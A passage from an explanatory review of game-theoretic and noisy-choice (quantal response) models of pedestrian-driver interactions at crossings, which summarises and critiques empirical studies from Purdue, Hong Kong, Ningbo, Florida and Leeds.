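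People also learn little about rare events from experience. Someone may cross carelessly for years without being hit, and so never learn how large the risk was. Experience also does not always make behaviour more self-interested. Bjørnskau and colleagues thought that people might learn to take advantage of self-driving shuttles but later stop, once they saw the shuttles as weak road users whom it would be wrong to bully. In that case, experience would change what people want as well as what they expect.

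An equilibrium can also be used to control a vehicle, since a computer can solve the game exactly and act on the solution. But the vehicle's best action depends on what people actually do. In the running example, the car yields six times in seven in the mixed equilibrium, which is as good as any other choice if 27% of pedestrians cross. If only 20% cross, the car loses an average of 4 seconds by going and 5.6 by yielding, so it should always go. If 40% cross, it loses 8 seconds by going and 5.2 by yielding, so it should always yield.

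Sarkar found in simulations that a "robust" planner, which allows for both strategic road users and those who follow simple rules, is suitable for an automated vehicle. Engineers who test such vehicles in simulation need simulated people who make mistakes even more, because leaders and followers who never err would give the vehicle no conflicts to handle.

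## Noisy-choice models, in which costly errors are rarer

The Sequential Chicken board game study treated one card in ten as random, which makes a disastrous mistake as likely as a trivial one. Noisy-choice models are more plausible because they make worse errors less likely.

### The logit choice rule

Most of these models use the logit rule. If crossing has an expected payoff of U_C and waiting has one of U_W, the pedestrian crosses with probability:

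P = e^(λU_C) / (e^(λU_C) + e^(λU_W)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(U_C − U_W)))

The rationality parameter λ sets how strongly choices depend on payoffs. When λ is zero, the pedestrian crosses half the time whatever the payoffs, and when it is very large, the pedestrian almost always takes the better action. With λ = 0.1 and payoffs in seconds, as in the running example, a person chooses the better of two actions 52% of the time when it is better by one second, 73% when it is better by 10 seconds and 98% when it is better by 40.

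This is the gap acceptance formula with λ times the difference in payoffs as the score, but that difference now depends on what the driver is likely to do.

Researchers derive the rule by adding to each payoff a random term that only the player knows. The term could represent a misjudged speed or a private reason, such as having a bus to catch. The formula treats both alike, so "noise" in these models does not always mean a mistake.

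### Quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, applied this kind of choice to games. In a quantal response equilibrium, all players choose noisily and hold correct beliefs about one another's choice probabilities. In level-k reasoning, players choose without error given their beliefs, but those beliefs can be wrong.

In the running example, crossing beats waiting by 42q − 36 seconds when the driver yields with probability q. Yielding beats going by 22p − 6 seconds when the pedestrian crosses with probability p. The equilibrium is a pair that satisfies both of these equations:

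p = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(42q − 36)))
q = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(22p − 6)))

The equations have no simple algebraic solution, but repeated substitution solves them. With λ = 0.1 and an initial guess that the driver yields half the time, the first equation gives p = 0.182. Putting that into the second gives q = 0.450, which lowers p to 0.153 when put back into the first. After several more rounds, the values converge to p = 0.142 and q = 0.428.

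The pedestrian thus crosses about 14% of the time and the driver yields about 43% of the time. They come into conflict in 8.1% of encounters, compared with 3.9% in the mixed equilibrium. Other values of λ give these results:

| λ | Pedestrian crosses | Driver yields | Conflict | Both hesitate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.05 | 32.8% | 51.5% | 15.9% | 34.6% |
| 0.1 | 14.2% | 42.8% | 8.1% | 36.8% |
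| 0.2 | 0.5% | 23.6% | 0.4% | 23.4% |

As λ rises from zero, the solution moves towards wait/go, where the car goes first. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that under the logit rule, in almost every game, the path of solutions leads to a single Nash equilibrium as the errors shrink to nothing. The path therefore selects one of the two pure equilibria, which the static game alone cannot do. Here it favours the car because stepping out at the wrong moment is so harmful to the pedestrian.

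### Changing what each player stands to lose

In the mixed equilibrium, a pedestrian crosses just as often when they have more to lose. Noisy-choice models correct this failure by predicting that the pedestrian crosses less often. The table below shows the effect of changing one payoff at a time, with λ set to 0.1.

| Change to the payoffs | Pedestrian crosses | Driver yields | Conflict | Both hesitate |
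|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | 42.8% | 8.1% | 36.8% |
| Pedestrian's loss from conflict doubles to −80 | 0.9% | 35.9% | 0.6% | 35.6% |
| Driver's loss from conflict doubles to −40 | 32.1% | 67.9% | 10.3% | 46.1% |

The pedestrian carrying a child now almost never steps out. The driver, who expects this, yields a little less often instead of more.

A fine on drivers who push through also raises yielding, as a city would expect, from 43% to 68%, and pedestrians cross more than twice as often. But conflicts rise from 8.1% to 10.3%, because many more pedestrians step out in front of drivers who still push through by mistake. The payoffs are invented, so these figures are not a forecast, but they show why a higher yielding rate alone does not prove that a crossing is safer.

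### A pedestrian who moves first

McKelvey and Palfrey extended quantal response equilibrium to games played in turn in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998). Each player chooses noisily at each decision point and expects later choices, including their own, to be noisy too. The game is still solved by backward induction, but with choice probabilities in place of best replies.

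Suppose the pedestrian moves first and λ is again 0.1. If the pedestrian has stepped out, yielding is 16 seconds better for the driver than going, so the driver yields 83% of the time. If the pedestrian has waited, going is 6 seconds better, so the driver goes 65% of the time and pointlessly stops the other 35%.

A pedestrian who crosses therefore expects to lose 0.168 × 40 = 6.7 seconds, and one who waits expects to lose 4.7 seconds. Without errors, moving first guaranteed the pedestrian the crossing, but with this much error waiting is the better choice. The pedestrian makes errors too, and crosses 45% of the time. If the loss from a conflict is 80 seconds instead of 40, the pedestrian crosses 29% of the time.

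Crossing becomes the better choice again once λ exceeds about 0.13, so a modest improvement in how reliably drivers respond would restore the first-mover advantage. Conflicts never occur in the leader-follower models, but in this one they occur in 7.6% of encounters at λ = 0.1.

The 1998 paper also shows that its predictions violate the invariance principle, which holds that people should play two games alike if the same table of strategies describes both. In the running example, the pedestrian crosses 45% of the time if the driver chooses after seeing the pedestrian's move, but 24% of the time if the driver commits noisily to one of the four possible plans beforehand. The driver makes more errors when planning for an event that seldom happens, because a bad plan for it lowers the average payoff only slightly. A perfectly rational driver would have no reason to behave differently in the two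 cases, but a real one might, so a modeller has to decide whether drivers make up their minds before or after they see someone step out.

### From motorway merging to campus crossings

Traffic researchers first used the idea for encounters between vehicles. According to *Game Theoretic Model for Lane Changing* (Arbis and Dixit, 2019), Barmpounakis and colleagues applied it to overtaking in 2016, but did not make each driver's payoffs depend on what the other was likely to do. Arbis and Dixit added this dependence in a model of motorway merging, where the joining driver chooses whether to merge or hold back and the driver already in the lane chooses whether to give way.

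Their data came from 45 minutes of recorded traffic at an on-ramp in Emeryville, California. They found 735 instances of a joining vehicle passing one in the adjacent lane and kept the 397 in which both were moving at 10 km/h or more. The payoffs included the distance left before the joining lane ended and the square of each vehicle's speed, because the energy of a crash grows with the square of speed.

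To estimate such a model, a researcher has to find the payoff weights and the equilibrium together, because each depends on the other. Arbis and Dixit guessed the two probabilities, found the weights that made the recorded choices most likely, used those weights to recalculate the probabilities, and repeated until the values stopped changing. Later studies of crossings adopted this procedure.

Zhang and Fricker applied it to pedestrians. In spring 2017 they filmed two one-way streets on the Purdue University campus in Indiana. Both had a 25 mph limit and crosswalks with "yield to pedestrian" signs instead of traffic lights. The video yielded 1,437 encounters. In each, the pedestrian either crossed at once or waited, and the driver either slowed or stopped, or kept going without slowing. They define conflict as the running example does, and call an encounter confusion when both hesitate.

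They started with more variables, including the pedestrian's sex and the number of people waiting, and dropped those that made no significant difference. The remaining payoffs are these, with the pedestrian's first:

| | Driver yields | Driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | (0.245v², Y) | (0, −1.072) |
| **Pedestrian waits** | (1.92 − 0.024r, Y) | (1.92 − 0.024r, 0.057w² − 1.072) |

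Here v is the pedestrian's speed on reaching the kerb and w is the car's speed, both in feet per second, and r is the straight-line distance in feet between the pedestrian and the car. The driver's payoff for yielding is Y = 0.054d − 0.0003d² − 0.464, where d is the car's distance from the point where the paths cross.

Brisk walkers gain more from crossing, and fast drivers gain more from continuing. The payoff for yielding rises with the car's distance up to about 90 feet (27 metres) and then falls. Zhang and Fricker suggest it falls because a driver further away has time to watch first, or may not need to slow down at all.

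Over the whole sample, the estimated chance was 85% that a pedestrian would cross and 48% that a driver would yield. If the two choices were independent, conflict would occur in 45% of encounters and confusion in 7%. That overstates conflict if pedestrians tend to cross in front of drivers who yield. Zhang and Fricker also calculated the average probability of conflict for eight subsets of their data and fitted a line relating it to how often drivers yielded. At a yielding rate of 48%, the line gives a conflict probability of about 29%.

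The 29% figure is less alarming than it sounds because the definition of a conflict covers many harmless events. It includes, for example, someone who crosses well ahead of a distant car whose driver has no need to slow down.

Zhang and Fricker raised each variable by 10% in turn and recalculated every encounter. The most useful result for controlling a crossing is that more distance usually lowered the chance of conflict for cars between 30 and 80 feet away. Higher speed barely changed that chance, because faster drivers yield less often but pedestrians also cross in front of them less often. Zhang and Fricker propose speed humps placed 40 to 50 feet before a crosswalk. Their measure counts conflicts but not how severe each might be, so the speed result is not an argument against lower speeds.

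### Weak points in the campus model

Zhang and Fricker's worked example shows a flaw in the payoffs. A car is 39 feet (12 metres) away and travelling at 28 feet per second (31 km/h), so it will arrive in 1.4 seconds. The driver's chance of yielding is practically zero, yet the model puts the pedestrian's chance of crossing at 31% (the published formulas give 34%). Hardly anyone would step out in front of a car that close if they knew it would not stop.

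This happens because the pedestrian's payoff for crossing in front of a driver who goes is always zero in the table, whatever the car's speed. Waiting is worth only 0.68 more in this case, so the logit rule predicts that a third of pedestrians step into the road. The model has no large penalty for a conflict like the −40 in the running example.

Another weakness is that small changes in the inputs can greatly change the predictions. For an average encounter, Zhang and Fricker list a payoff of 1.49 for waiting, but their formula gives 0.09 at the average distance. Solving the game with 1.49 gives a 19% chance of crossing and a 1% chance of yielding. With 0.09, the chances are 91% and 90%.

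They also write that McKelvey and Palfrey established that the solution is always unique. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that a solution always exists. Their uniqueness result concerns only which Nash equilibrium the solutions lead to as the errors vanish. The running example has a single solution at λ = 0.1, but more appear once λ passes about 0.27. At λ = 1 there are three:

| Solution at λ = 1 | Pedestrian crosses | Driver yields |
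|---|---|---|
| Cars go first | 0% | 0.2% |
| In between | 34.9% | 84.2% |
| Pedestrians go first | 99.8% | 100% |

The problem also arises with Zhang and Fricker's fitted payoffs. In one case, a pedestrian reaches the kerb at 5 feet per second while a car travelling at 15 feet per second is 38 feet from the conflict point and 40 feet from the pedestrian. In one solution, the pedestrian crosses 99% of the time and the driver yields 89% of the time. In another, the pedestrian crosses 28% of the time and the driver almost never yields. The published six-step calculation, started from the values in its worked example, converges to neither solution and oscillates indefinitely.

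A theory can reasonably have several solutions, since real streets may well have different conventions. But a warning system, which is the use Zhang and Fricker have in mind, needs to report one probability of conflict. Researchers can usually detect multiple solutions by running the calculation from several starting points. The e-bike study described below did this and found that its starting values made no difference.

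### Crossing on red, and e-bikes

Pedestrians who ignore a red light have to negotiate with drivers much as they would at an unsignalised crossing. For *A two-stage safety evaluation model for the red light running behaviour*, Zhu, Sze and colleagues (2021) filmed four crossings in Hong Kong for eight hours each and saw 1,051 people cross on red. They analysed 349 encounters with vehicles at two moments, when the pedestrian was at the kerb and again when close to the vehicle's path.

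At the kerb, the estimated chance was 35% that the pedestrian would cross and 48% that the driver would yield. Near the vehicle's path, these chances were 47% and 51%. The average probability of conflict, calculated separately for each encounter, was 10.7% at the kerb and 11.6% near the vehicle's path. Multiplying the overall chances of crossing and not yielding would have given much higher figures of 18% and 23%.

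Men and fast walkers were more likely to cross, while people who had already waited longer were less likely to. Drivers of heavy vehicles were less likely to yield, which worries Zhu and colleagues because these vehicles do the most harm. All the encounters involved someone who eventually crossed on red, so the estimates describe people willing to break the rule and provide little information about those who waited for the light to change.

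Zhu and colleagues also found that encounters were riskier with faster vehicles and male pedestrians. They graded risk by the gap in time between the two road users' expected arrivals. The top grade required a gap of less than 2.5 seconds and a conflict probability, calculated from the game, above 7.5%. The link they report between a driver who is likely to yield and a lower risk therefore follows partly from how they defined risk.

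*Vehicles, Pedestrians, and E-bikes* compares three pairings of road users at crossroads in Ningbo, China, where vehicles may turn right on red. It uses 503 encounters from thirty hours of video. The payoffs depend on each road user's speed divided by distance, so a faster or closer opponent poses a greater threat.

| | Car turning, pedestrian crossing | Car turning, e-bike crossing | E-bike turning, pedestrian crossing |
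|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 217 | 226 | 60 |
| Chance of crossing | 83% | 69% | 51% |
| Chance of yielding | 59% | 40% | 24% |
| Conflict | 33.9% | 41.8% | 38.3% |
| Confusion | 9.9% | 12.2% | 12.0% |
| Estimated λ | 5.3 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

The paper concludes that drivers and pedestrians have reached an understanding, in which pedestrians tend to cross and drivers tend to yield, but that e-bike riders are not part of it. The recorded choices broadly support this, as drivers yielded to 65% of pedestrians, while turning e-bike riders yielded to only 33%.

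The conflict figures are less reliable because the paper multiplies overall probabilities. The same shortcut would have nearly doubled the Hong Kong figures. The estimated probabilities also differ from the shares observed in the video. Multiplying the observed shares gives 27%, 34% and 34%, so conflict is still least likely between cars and pedestrians, but the two pairings with e-bikes look the same.

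### Rationality that changes during an encounter

Using a single λ for a whole encounter assumes that people are equally careful at 40 metres and at 4 metres. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* lets λ vary with distance. It uses 132 minutes of drone footage from two junctions in Florida where drivers turning left had to find a gap in oncoming traffic. The researchers extracted 819 moments when a turning car and an oncoming car were in each other's way, and trained a small neural network to find λ at each distance together with the weights on safety, speed and right of way.

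The oncoming driver's λ rose steadily towards the conflict point, while the turning driver's peaked at 12 metres and then fell. The model picked the recorded acceleration about 79% of the time for both drivers on data held back from training. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers kept the version of the network that scored best on the test data.

They also ran 1,000 simulated encounters with each of three models:

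| | Fitted noisy model | Noisy model before fitting | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 19 | 15 | 23 |
| Average time to finish | 9.11 s | 9.17 s | 10.20 s |
| Average fuel | 37.16 mL | 37.22 mL | 42.98 mL |

Both noisy models were quicker and used less fuel than the Nash version, but fitting improved the results very little. The advantage over Nash probably comes from how the simulation turned probabilities into movement. The Nash cars always took one of the listed accelerations, which led to hard braking. The noisy cars took a blend of the most likely acceleration and the average of all of them, so the noise in their choices made the ride smoother. The collision counts are too similar to show which model is safer.

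Dang and colleagues let an automated car estimate the λ of the pedestrian in front of it. The car starts with a guess about λ and how many steps ahead the pedestrian reasons. Every 0.8 seconds it compares what the pedestrian did with what each type of pedestrian would probably have done, and shifts its beliefs towards the types that fit. It then works out the likely results of several possible accelerations and picks one.

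In one simulation, with the car 46 metres away at about 9.3 metres per second, the planner predicted that the pedestrian would cross and slowed the car. In a second, with the car at 34 metres, it predicted that the pedestrian would wait and braked only gently. A third simulation repeated the second, but the researchers made the pedestrian walk out anyway. The planner's estimate of the pedestrian's λ dropped sharply, and the car braked at about 3 metres per second squared.

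The last case also shows how uncertain the planner's label of "irrational" is. At that speed the car needed about 3.6 seconds to arrive, and the pedestrian needed about 3 seconds to get clear of its path. The pedestrian would have narrowly made it across even if the car hadn't braked, so somebody in a hurry, or with more nerve, might reasonably have gone. This hardly matters for safety, because braking was the right response whether or not the pedestrian was rational.

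Dang and colleagues took 100 starting situations from an earlier virtual reality experiment with human drivers and simulated each one 100 times. The car hit the pedestrian in 0.15% of runs. It yielded in 75%, compared with 51% for the human drivers, and it was slightly faster on average and braked less hard. The simulated pedestrians followed the same kind of model that the planner used to predict them, so this test was easier than one with real pedestrians.

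### What λ measures

The logit rule multiplies λ by the difference in payoffs, and only the product affects behaviour. If every loss in the running example were twice as large and λ were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the probabilities would be the same. Observed choices are therefore not enough to estimate separately how rational people are and how much they care about the outcome.

Zhang and Fricker avoid the question by leaving λ out, which amounts to setting it to 1 and letting the payoff weights absorb the scale. The e-bike study estimates λ as well as a full set of weights, but halving λ and doubling every weight would leave each prediction unchanged. The extra parameter therefore can't improve the fit, although the study says it does. The λ values of 5.3, 4.4 and 2.2 depend on where the search for the best weights happened to stop, so the lower values in the two e-bike pairings don't show that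 people there were less rational, contrary to the study's interpretation.

Researchers can measure λ only if something else fixes the size of the payoffs. Laboratory studies use money for this. On a street, a researcher could set the value of a second's delay at 1 and express all other payoffs in seconds, as in the running example. Even then, a low λ for one group might mean that its members make more errors, or that they care less about a second's delay.

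The left-turn study does fix the scale, by scaling its payoffs to between 0 and 1 and making the weights add up to 1. But its changing λ is ambiguous in a similar way. An oncoming driver may choose more consistently near the conflict point because they are paying closer attention, or because more is at stake there than the payoffs reflect.

### Whether noise can explain anything

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) raise a deeper objection in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*. They prove that if the researcher may choose the distribution of the random terms freely, quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in any game with a table of payoffs, so a good fit would be no evidence for the model.

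Suppose, for instance, that drivers in the running example yield half the time, so waiting is 15 seconds better than crossing, yet 90% of pedestrians cross. Let the random term add 20 seconds to the payoff for crossing nine times in ten and subtract 180 seconds the tenth time. The term averages zero, as an unbiased error should, and the model predicts that exactly 90% cross.

But nobody fits a model with noise like that. The logit rule has a fixed shape, so once the payoffs and λ are set, there is nothing left to adjust. A more general answer requires only that better actions are more likely, and that raising an action's payoff makes people choose it more often. Goeree and colleagues proposed conditions of this kind in 2005. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* also requires that the noise treat players or actions alike, and works out what the theory then allows in almost every game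 with two players and two actions.

In the running example, the rule that better actions are more likely is enough by itself to exclude all but 29% of the possible combinations of crossing and yielding rates. Pedestrians can cross more than half the time only if drivers yield more than 6/7 of the time, and drivers can yield more than half the time only if more than 3/11 of pedestrians cross. The rule therefore excludes the combination in which 90% of pedestrians cross and drivers yield half the time.

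The logit version can also fail on real data. In Goeree and Holt's matching pennies game, 96% of the first players chose top when it could earn them 320 cents, while Nash equilibrium predicts 50%. The logit equilibrium correctly predicts a share above 50%, but no single value of λ shared by both players raises it above about 85%, so the model underestimates the effect.

In traffic studies these restrictions constrain the models much less, because the researchers estimate the payoffs too. The left-turn model has 30 free weights for each driver, besides the values of λ, and these weights were estimated from fewer than 600 moments. Zhang and Fricker support their model by showing that its calculated conflict is lower in the subsets where more drivers yielded. This result is nearly automatic, because the formula for conflict multiplies by the chance of not yielding.

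Arbis and Dixit held back a random 30% of their data in each of ten runs, which guards against fitting chance patterns in the sample. It does not test whether the payoffs reflect what drivers and pedestrians care about, since the held-back encounters come from the same road. To test that, a researcher would have to estimate the weights at one crossing, change something the payoffs include, such as the speed of approaching cars, and check whether drivers and pedestrians respond as the fitted model predicts.

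## Tests of Nash equilibrium against noisy models on observed crossings

Most researchers who fitted noisy models to crossings did not also fit a Nash equilibrium to the same encounters, so their results do not show how much the noise helped. Kalantari and colleagues ran an experiment to compare the two approaches directly, and knew of no earlier study that had done so for drivers and pedestrians.

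### Two linked simulators

Researchers at the University of Leeds connected a driving simulator to a room whose walls and floor display a virtual street, so that a real driver and a real pedestrian could meet without danger. The driver sat in a Jaguar inside a projection dome and saw the pedestrian as a cluster of pink spheres that followed markers on the pedestrian's body. The researchers paired 32 drivers with 32 pedestrians and asked everyone to imagine that they were late for an important meeting but also wanted to stay safe. They reminded drivers that pedestrians have priority at zebra crossings.

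In each trial, the pedestrian stood behind a bus stop until a tone sounded, then stepped up to the kerb and either crossed one lane or waited. Half of the trials were at a zebra crossing and half were at a spot with no markings. The car approached with one of five time gaps. Each driver-pedestrian pair completed four trials for every combination of gap and crossing type, 40 in total. One recording failed, leaving 1,279 trials across all pairs.

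The published paper gives the gaps as 3 to 7 seconds in its description of the experiment, but its results include a gap of 2 seconds. According to the companion paper, *Who goes first?*, a chapter of Kalantari's thesis, the car was 3 to 7 seconds from the crossing when the tone sounded. For the models, the researchers subtracted the second that pedestrians took to reach the kerb. The gaps below are those at the kerb, from 2 to 6 seconds.

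At zebra crossings, every pedestrian went first when the gap was 4 seconds or more, and nine of the 32 went first every time. At unmarked crossings, three pedestrians never went first, and even at the longest gap only a little over 80% did. The thesis's regression coefficients imply that a zebra crossing increased a pedestrian's chance of going first by the same amount as 2.7 extra seconds of gap. Pedestrians who had waited longer since the previous trial were less likely to go first. Scores on a questionnaire about how much people care about others' outcomes did not significantly predict who went first.

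Nobody collided. In fewer than 1% of trials the pedestrian stepped out so late that the driver had to brake hard or swerve.

### Two payoff tables, two solutions and a logit model

The researchers compared five ways of predicting whether the pedestrian would go first, including the one-person logit model of gap acceptance, which has a separate constant for each type of crossing.

The other four combine two payoff tables with two ways of solving them. The original table is by Wu and colleagues. The revised table adds the penalties mentioned earlier, for mutual hesitation and for pushing ahead without priority. The penalty for pushing ahead falls on the driver at a zebra crossing and on the pedestrian elsewhere. A road user who gives way also loses both the car's arrival time and the pedestrian's crossing time.

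The researchers solved each payoff table using both the mixed equilibrium and the dual accumulator, a model Golman, Bhatia and Kane published in 2020. The dual accumulator is based on psychological models in which people gradually build up a preference for one option until they choose. In the dual accumulator, this preference comes from the payoffs, weighted by what each player currently expects the other to do.

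### The dual accumulator step by step

Each player keeps a running value for each of their two actions. All the values start at zero, so neither player has a preference and each expects the other to choose either action half the time. At every step, the model updates the value of crossing like this:

V(t) = γ × V(t − 1) + ω × E(t − 1)

Here E is the pedestrian's expected payoff from crossing, given the driver's current probabilities, ω is the weight on E, and γ is the weight on the old value. The model updates the value of waiting and the values of the driver's two actions in the same way. The logit rule then turns each player's two values into probabilities, which become the other player's beliefs at the next step. The process stops when the probabilities change by less than 0.001 between steps.

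In the running example, λ = 0.1 and both weights are one half. A pedestrian who expects the driver to yield half the time expects to lose 20 seconds by crossing and 5 by waiting. The new values are half of these, −10 and −2.5, so the pedestrian crosses 32% of the time. The driver expects the pedestrian to cross half the time, which gives new values of −2.5 for yielding and −5 for going, so the driver yields 56% of the time. Each player then responds to the other's new probability.

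| Step | Pedestrian crosses | Driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 32% | 56% |
| 2 | 27% | 54% |
| 3 | 24% | 52% |
| 5 | 20% | 49% |
| Final values | 14% | 43% |

The final values are those of the quantal response equilibrium for the same payoffs and the same λ. The Leeds version sets ω = 1 − γ, so a value stops changing only when it equals the expected payoff. Each player then applies the logit rule to correct expectations about the other, which is the condition for a quantal response equilibrium. The weight ω affects how fast the players reach the equilibrium but not the final values, provided that the process does not stop early and the game has only one such equilibrium. The Leeds study is therefore in effect a test of quantal response equilibrium, although the paper does not mention this.

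Golman and colleagues' original model instead sets both weights to 1, so the values keep adding up and choices become less random the longer a player deliberates. Players also sample one of the other's possible actions at a time instead of averaging over them. Kalantari and colleagues chose the model partly because it had predicted held-out choices in economic games better than quantal response equilibrium, level-k reasoning and the cognitive hierarchy did. That advantage may not carry over to a version that settles at the quantal response equilibrium.

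### How well the five models fitted

The table gives the fit reported in the thesis. The error is the root mean squared error, a typical distance between the predicted and observed probabilities of the pedestrian going first. The fourth column, calculated from the published likelihoods, gives the geometric mean of the probabilities each model assigned to what happened in each trial. Lower AIC and BIC scores are better, and both penalise extra parameters, BIC more heavily.

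| Model | Error at zebra crossings | Error at unmarked crossings | Probability given to the outcome | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs, mixed equilibrium | 0.262 | 0.339 | 65% | 96 | 1,284 | 1,778 |
| Original payoffs, dual accumulator | 0.209 | 0.290 | 69% | 99 | 1,157 | 1,667 |
| Revised payoffs, mixed equilibrium | 0.237 | 0.568 | 52% | 160 | 1,985 | 2,810 |
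| Revised payoffs, dual accumulator | 0.088 | 0.139 | 86% | 162 | 706 | 1,541 |
| One-person logit | 0.150 | 0.195 | 78% | 128 | 885 | 1,544 |

The dual accumulator model with the revised payoffs fitted best. Kalantari and colleagues report that it reduced the error by 70% at zebra crossings and 67% at unmarked ones, compared with a baseline that used the original payoffs and the mixed equilibrium. The error values in the thesis give smaller reductions of 66% and 59%.

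The logit model came second, ahead of three of the four games, although it treats the driver as part of the environment rather than as a decision-maker. It nearly ties the winning game on BIC (1,544 against 1,541) but is clearly behind on AIC. The gap is larger on AIC because the winning game has 34 more parameters, which BIC penalizes more heavily than AIC does.

All the models have many parameters because the researchers fitted them to each pair separately. The winning model has five payoff parameters for each pair, estimated from 40 yes-or-no outcomes, plus two that all the pairs share. Fitting the pairs separately captures the large differences between people, which a single average curve would have hidden. But with only four trials for each combination of gap and crossing, much of what looks like a personal pattern could be luck. Someone who crosses half the time on average will often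 cross once or three times in four trials, and a flexible model can fit that random variation.

The researchers fitted the models only to data on who went first. A game model also predicts how often the driver yields, but none of the scores in the table measures this, so the researchers did not directly test the part of the model that distinguishes it from a model of the pedestrian alone.

### Payoffs that ignored the zebra crossing

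The baseline was a weak comparison because Wu and colleagues' payoffs contain no term for the type of crossing, an omission unrelated to the assumption of rationality. For a given gap and waiting time, the baseline therefore predicts the same behaviour at a zebra crossing as at an unmarked one, although the type of crossing made an enormous difference in the experiment. The logit model and the revised payoffs both include the type of crossing, so a good part of the 70% and 67% reductions comes from this added information.

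The rows with the original payoffs show the effect of changing only the solution, since neither model there accounts for the type of crossing. Replacing the mixed equilibrium with the dual accumulator reduces the error by 20% at zebra crossings and 14% at unmarked ones. These reductions are much smaller than the headline figures.

The mixed equilibrium did worse with the revised payoffs than with the original ones. Despite having 160 parameters, it gave the observed outcomes an average probability of 52%, hardly better than a coin toss. It did worse because the revised table represents a zebra crossing as a penalty for drivers who push ahead. In the mixed equilibrium, this penalty makes pedestrians cross less often, as the fine does in the running example.

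For the driver to be indifferent, the published formulas require these probabilities of crossing:

Zebra: P = (a·t_v·(1 + m) − n·k) / (a·(c·t_v + m·t_v − t_p))

Unmarked: P = (a·t_v·(1 + m) + k) / (2k + a·(c·t_v + m·t_v − t_p))

As before, k is the risk, t_v is the car's time to the crossing, t_p is the pedestrian's crossing time, a converts seconds into risk, and c penalises a conflict. The new terms are m, which penalises mutual hesitation, and n, which penalises pushing ahead without priority. Suppose the car is four seconds away and the pedestrian needs 3.5 seconds to cross, with a = 0.25, c = 1.8 and m = n = 1.2. The pedestrian then crosses 89% of the time at the zebra crossing and 93% at the unmarked one.

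The order is the same for any values within the ranges the researchers allowed, as long as the probability at the zebra crossing stays below 1. The model cannot predict that people cross more readily at a zebra crossing, which is the most obvious pattern in the data. Its error of 0.568 at unmarked crossings is what one would expect from a model that predicts pedestrians will step into the road there.

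Kalantari and colleagues also attribute the poor fit to this dependence on the opponent's payoffs, and doubt that any other payoff table could make the mixed equilibrium beat their model. They conclude that road users do not play the Nash equilibrium. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they tested only the mixed equilibrium, one of the game's three. At a zebra crossing, the equilibrium in which the pedestrian crosses and the driver yields describes most of what happened. A model that used right of way to select between the pure equilibria, and allowed for some mistakes, might have done much better than the mixed one, but they did not test one.

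The researchers also restricted the mixed equilibrium's parameters so that its formula never gave a probability below 0 or above 1. When the formula gives a value outside that range, the driver prefers one action whatever the pedestrian does, so the game has a single pure equilibrium. A fair test would have used that equilibrium as the prediction. The restriction removed the cases in which Nash equilibrium makes its clearest predictions.

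### Steps and seconds

Kalantari and colleagues also checked whether the number of steps the dual accumulator takes to settle matches how long people take to decide, measured as the time between a pedestrian's arrival at the kerb and the start of crossing. Across 823 trials, the rank correlation was 0.213, so the model's ranking accounts for less than 5% of the variation in the observed ranking. Even a correlation this weak is statistically significant with so many trials.

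The correlation is too weak to support the claim in the paper's abstract that the model can predict which interactions will take longest to resolve. In one example the researchers examine, the model took 895 steps to predict that the pedestrian would wait, while the real pedestrian set off after 1.2 seconds. They suggest that gender and personality, which the model leaves out, might explain such cases.

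### The same models on two streets

Kalantari's thesis repeats the comparison on real traffic. Cameras recorded two zebra crossings in Leeds for a week each in May 2022. One was ordinary and the other was staggered, with a refuge in the middle of the road. An algorithm found 813 possible encounters between one pedestrian and one car. After watching the videos, Kalantari removed 251 of them, mostly because the pedestrian was not heading for the crossing, several people were crossing together, or a bus or lorry was involved. In 76% of the remaining 562 encounters, the pedestrian went first.

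This time each model had a single set of parameters for everyone. Kalantari also dropped the extra penalty for lacking priority from the payoffs, since both sites were zebra crossings, and replaced the pedestrian's waiting time in the logit model with the car's distance and speed. The table shows the AIC scores.

| Model | Parameters | Ordinary crossing | Staggered crossing | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
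| Original payoffs, mixed equilibrium | 2 | 129.6 | 247.3 | 375.4 |
| Original payoffs, dual accumulator | 2 | 111.6 | 271.8 | 371.3 |
| Revised payoffs, mixed equilibrium | 3 | 159.7 | 289.1 | 459.1 |
| Revised payoffs, dual accumulator | 3 | 116.2 | 273.5 | 366.7 |
| One-person logit | 4 | 119.8 | 242.9 | 376.9 |

The dual accumulator with the revised payoffs came first again on the combined data, but most of the gaps were smaller. With the original payoffs, the mixed equilibrium was only about 4 points behind the dual accumulator and slightly ahead of the logit model, but with the revised payoffs it was still far behind. Kalantari suggests that the gaps narrowed because the models no longer had to capture individual differences. Another likely reason is that both sites were zebra crossings, so models that do not distinguish zebra crossings from other crossings were no longer at a disadvantage.

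At the staggered crossing, the original mixed equilibrium beat both noisy models by more than 20 points. This is weak evidence against the noisy models, because the fits are probably unreliable. A model fitted separately to each crossing can't do worse overall than the same model with one set of parameters for both, yet the published likelihoods for both dual accumulator models are worse when fitted separately. The parameter search must have stopped too early at one of the sites, most likely the staggered crossing, where both models fit unexpectedly poorly.

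The thesis also contains the only test, among the studies covered here, of how well fitted parameters transfer from one setting to another. Kalantari used the parameters estimated for each of the 32 simulator pairs to predict the 562 street encounters. None of the five models predicted behaviour on the street well, though the original mixed equilibrium and the revised payoffs with the dual accumulator did slightly better than the others.

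The failure has several possible causes. Participants in the simulator were aged 19 to 50 and believed they were late, and their waiting time since the previous trial strongly affected their behaviour. On the street, hardly anyone waited more than 5 seconds, so Kalantari set waiting time to zero. Drivers who let a pedestrian go first lost an average of 4.5 seconds in the simulator and 2.6 seconds on the street, which suggests that the instructions or the equipment made the simulated encounters more competitive. A pedestrian's estimated parameters may therefore depend as much on the experiment as on the person.

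### Cyclists in Gothenburg

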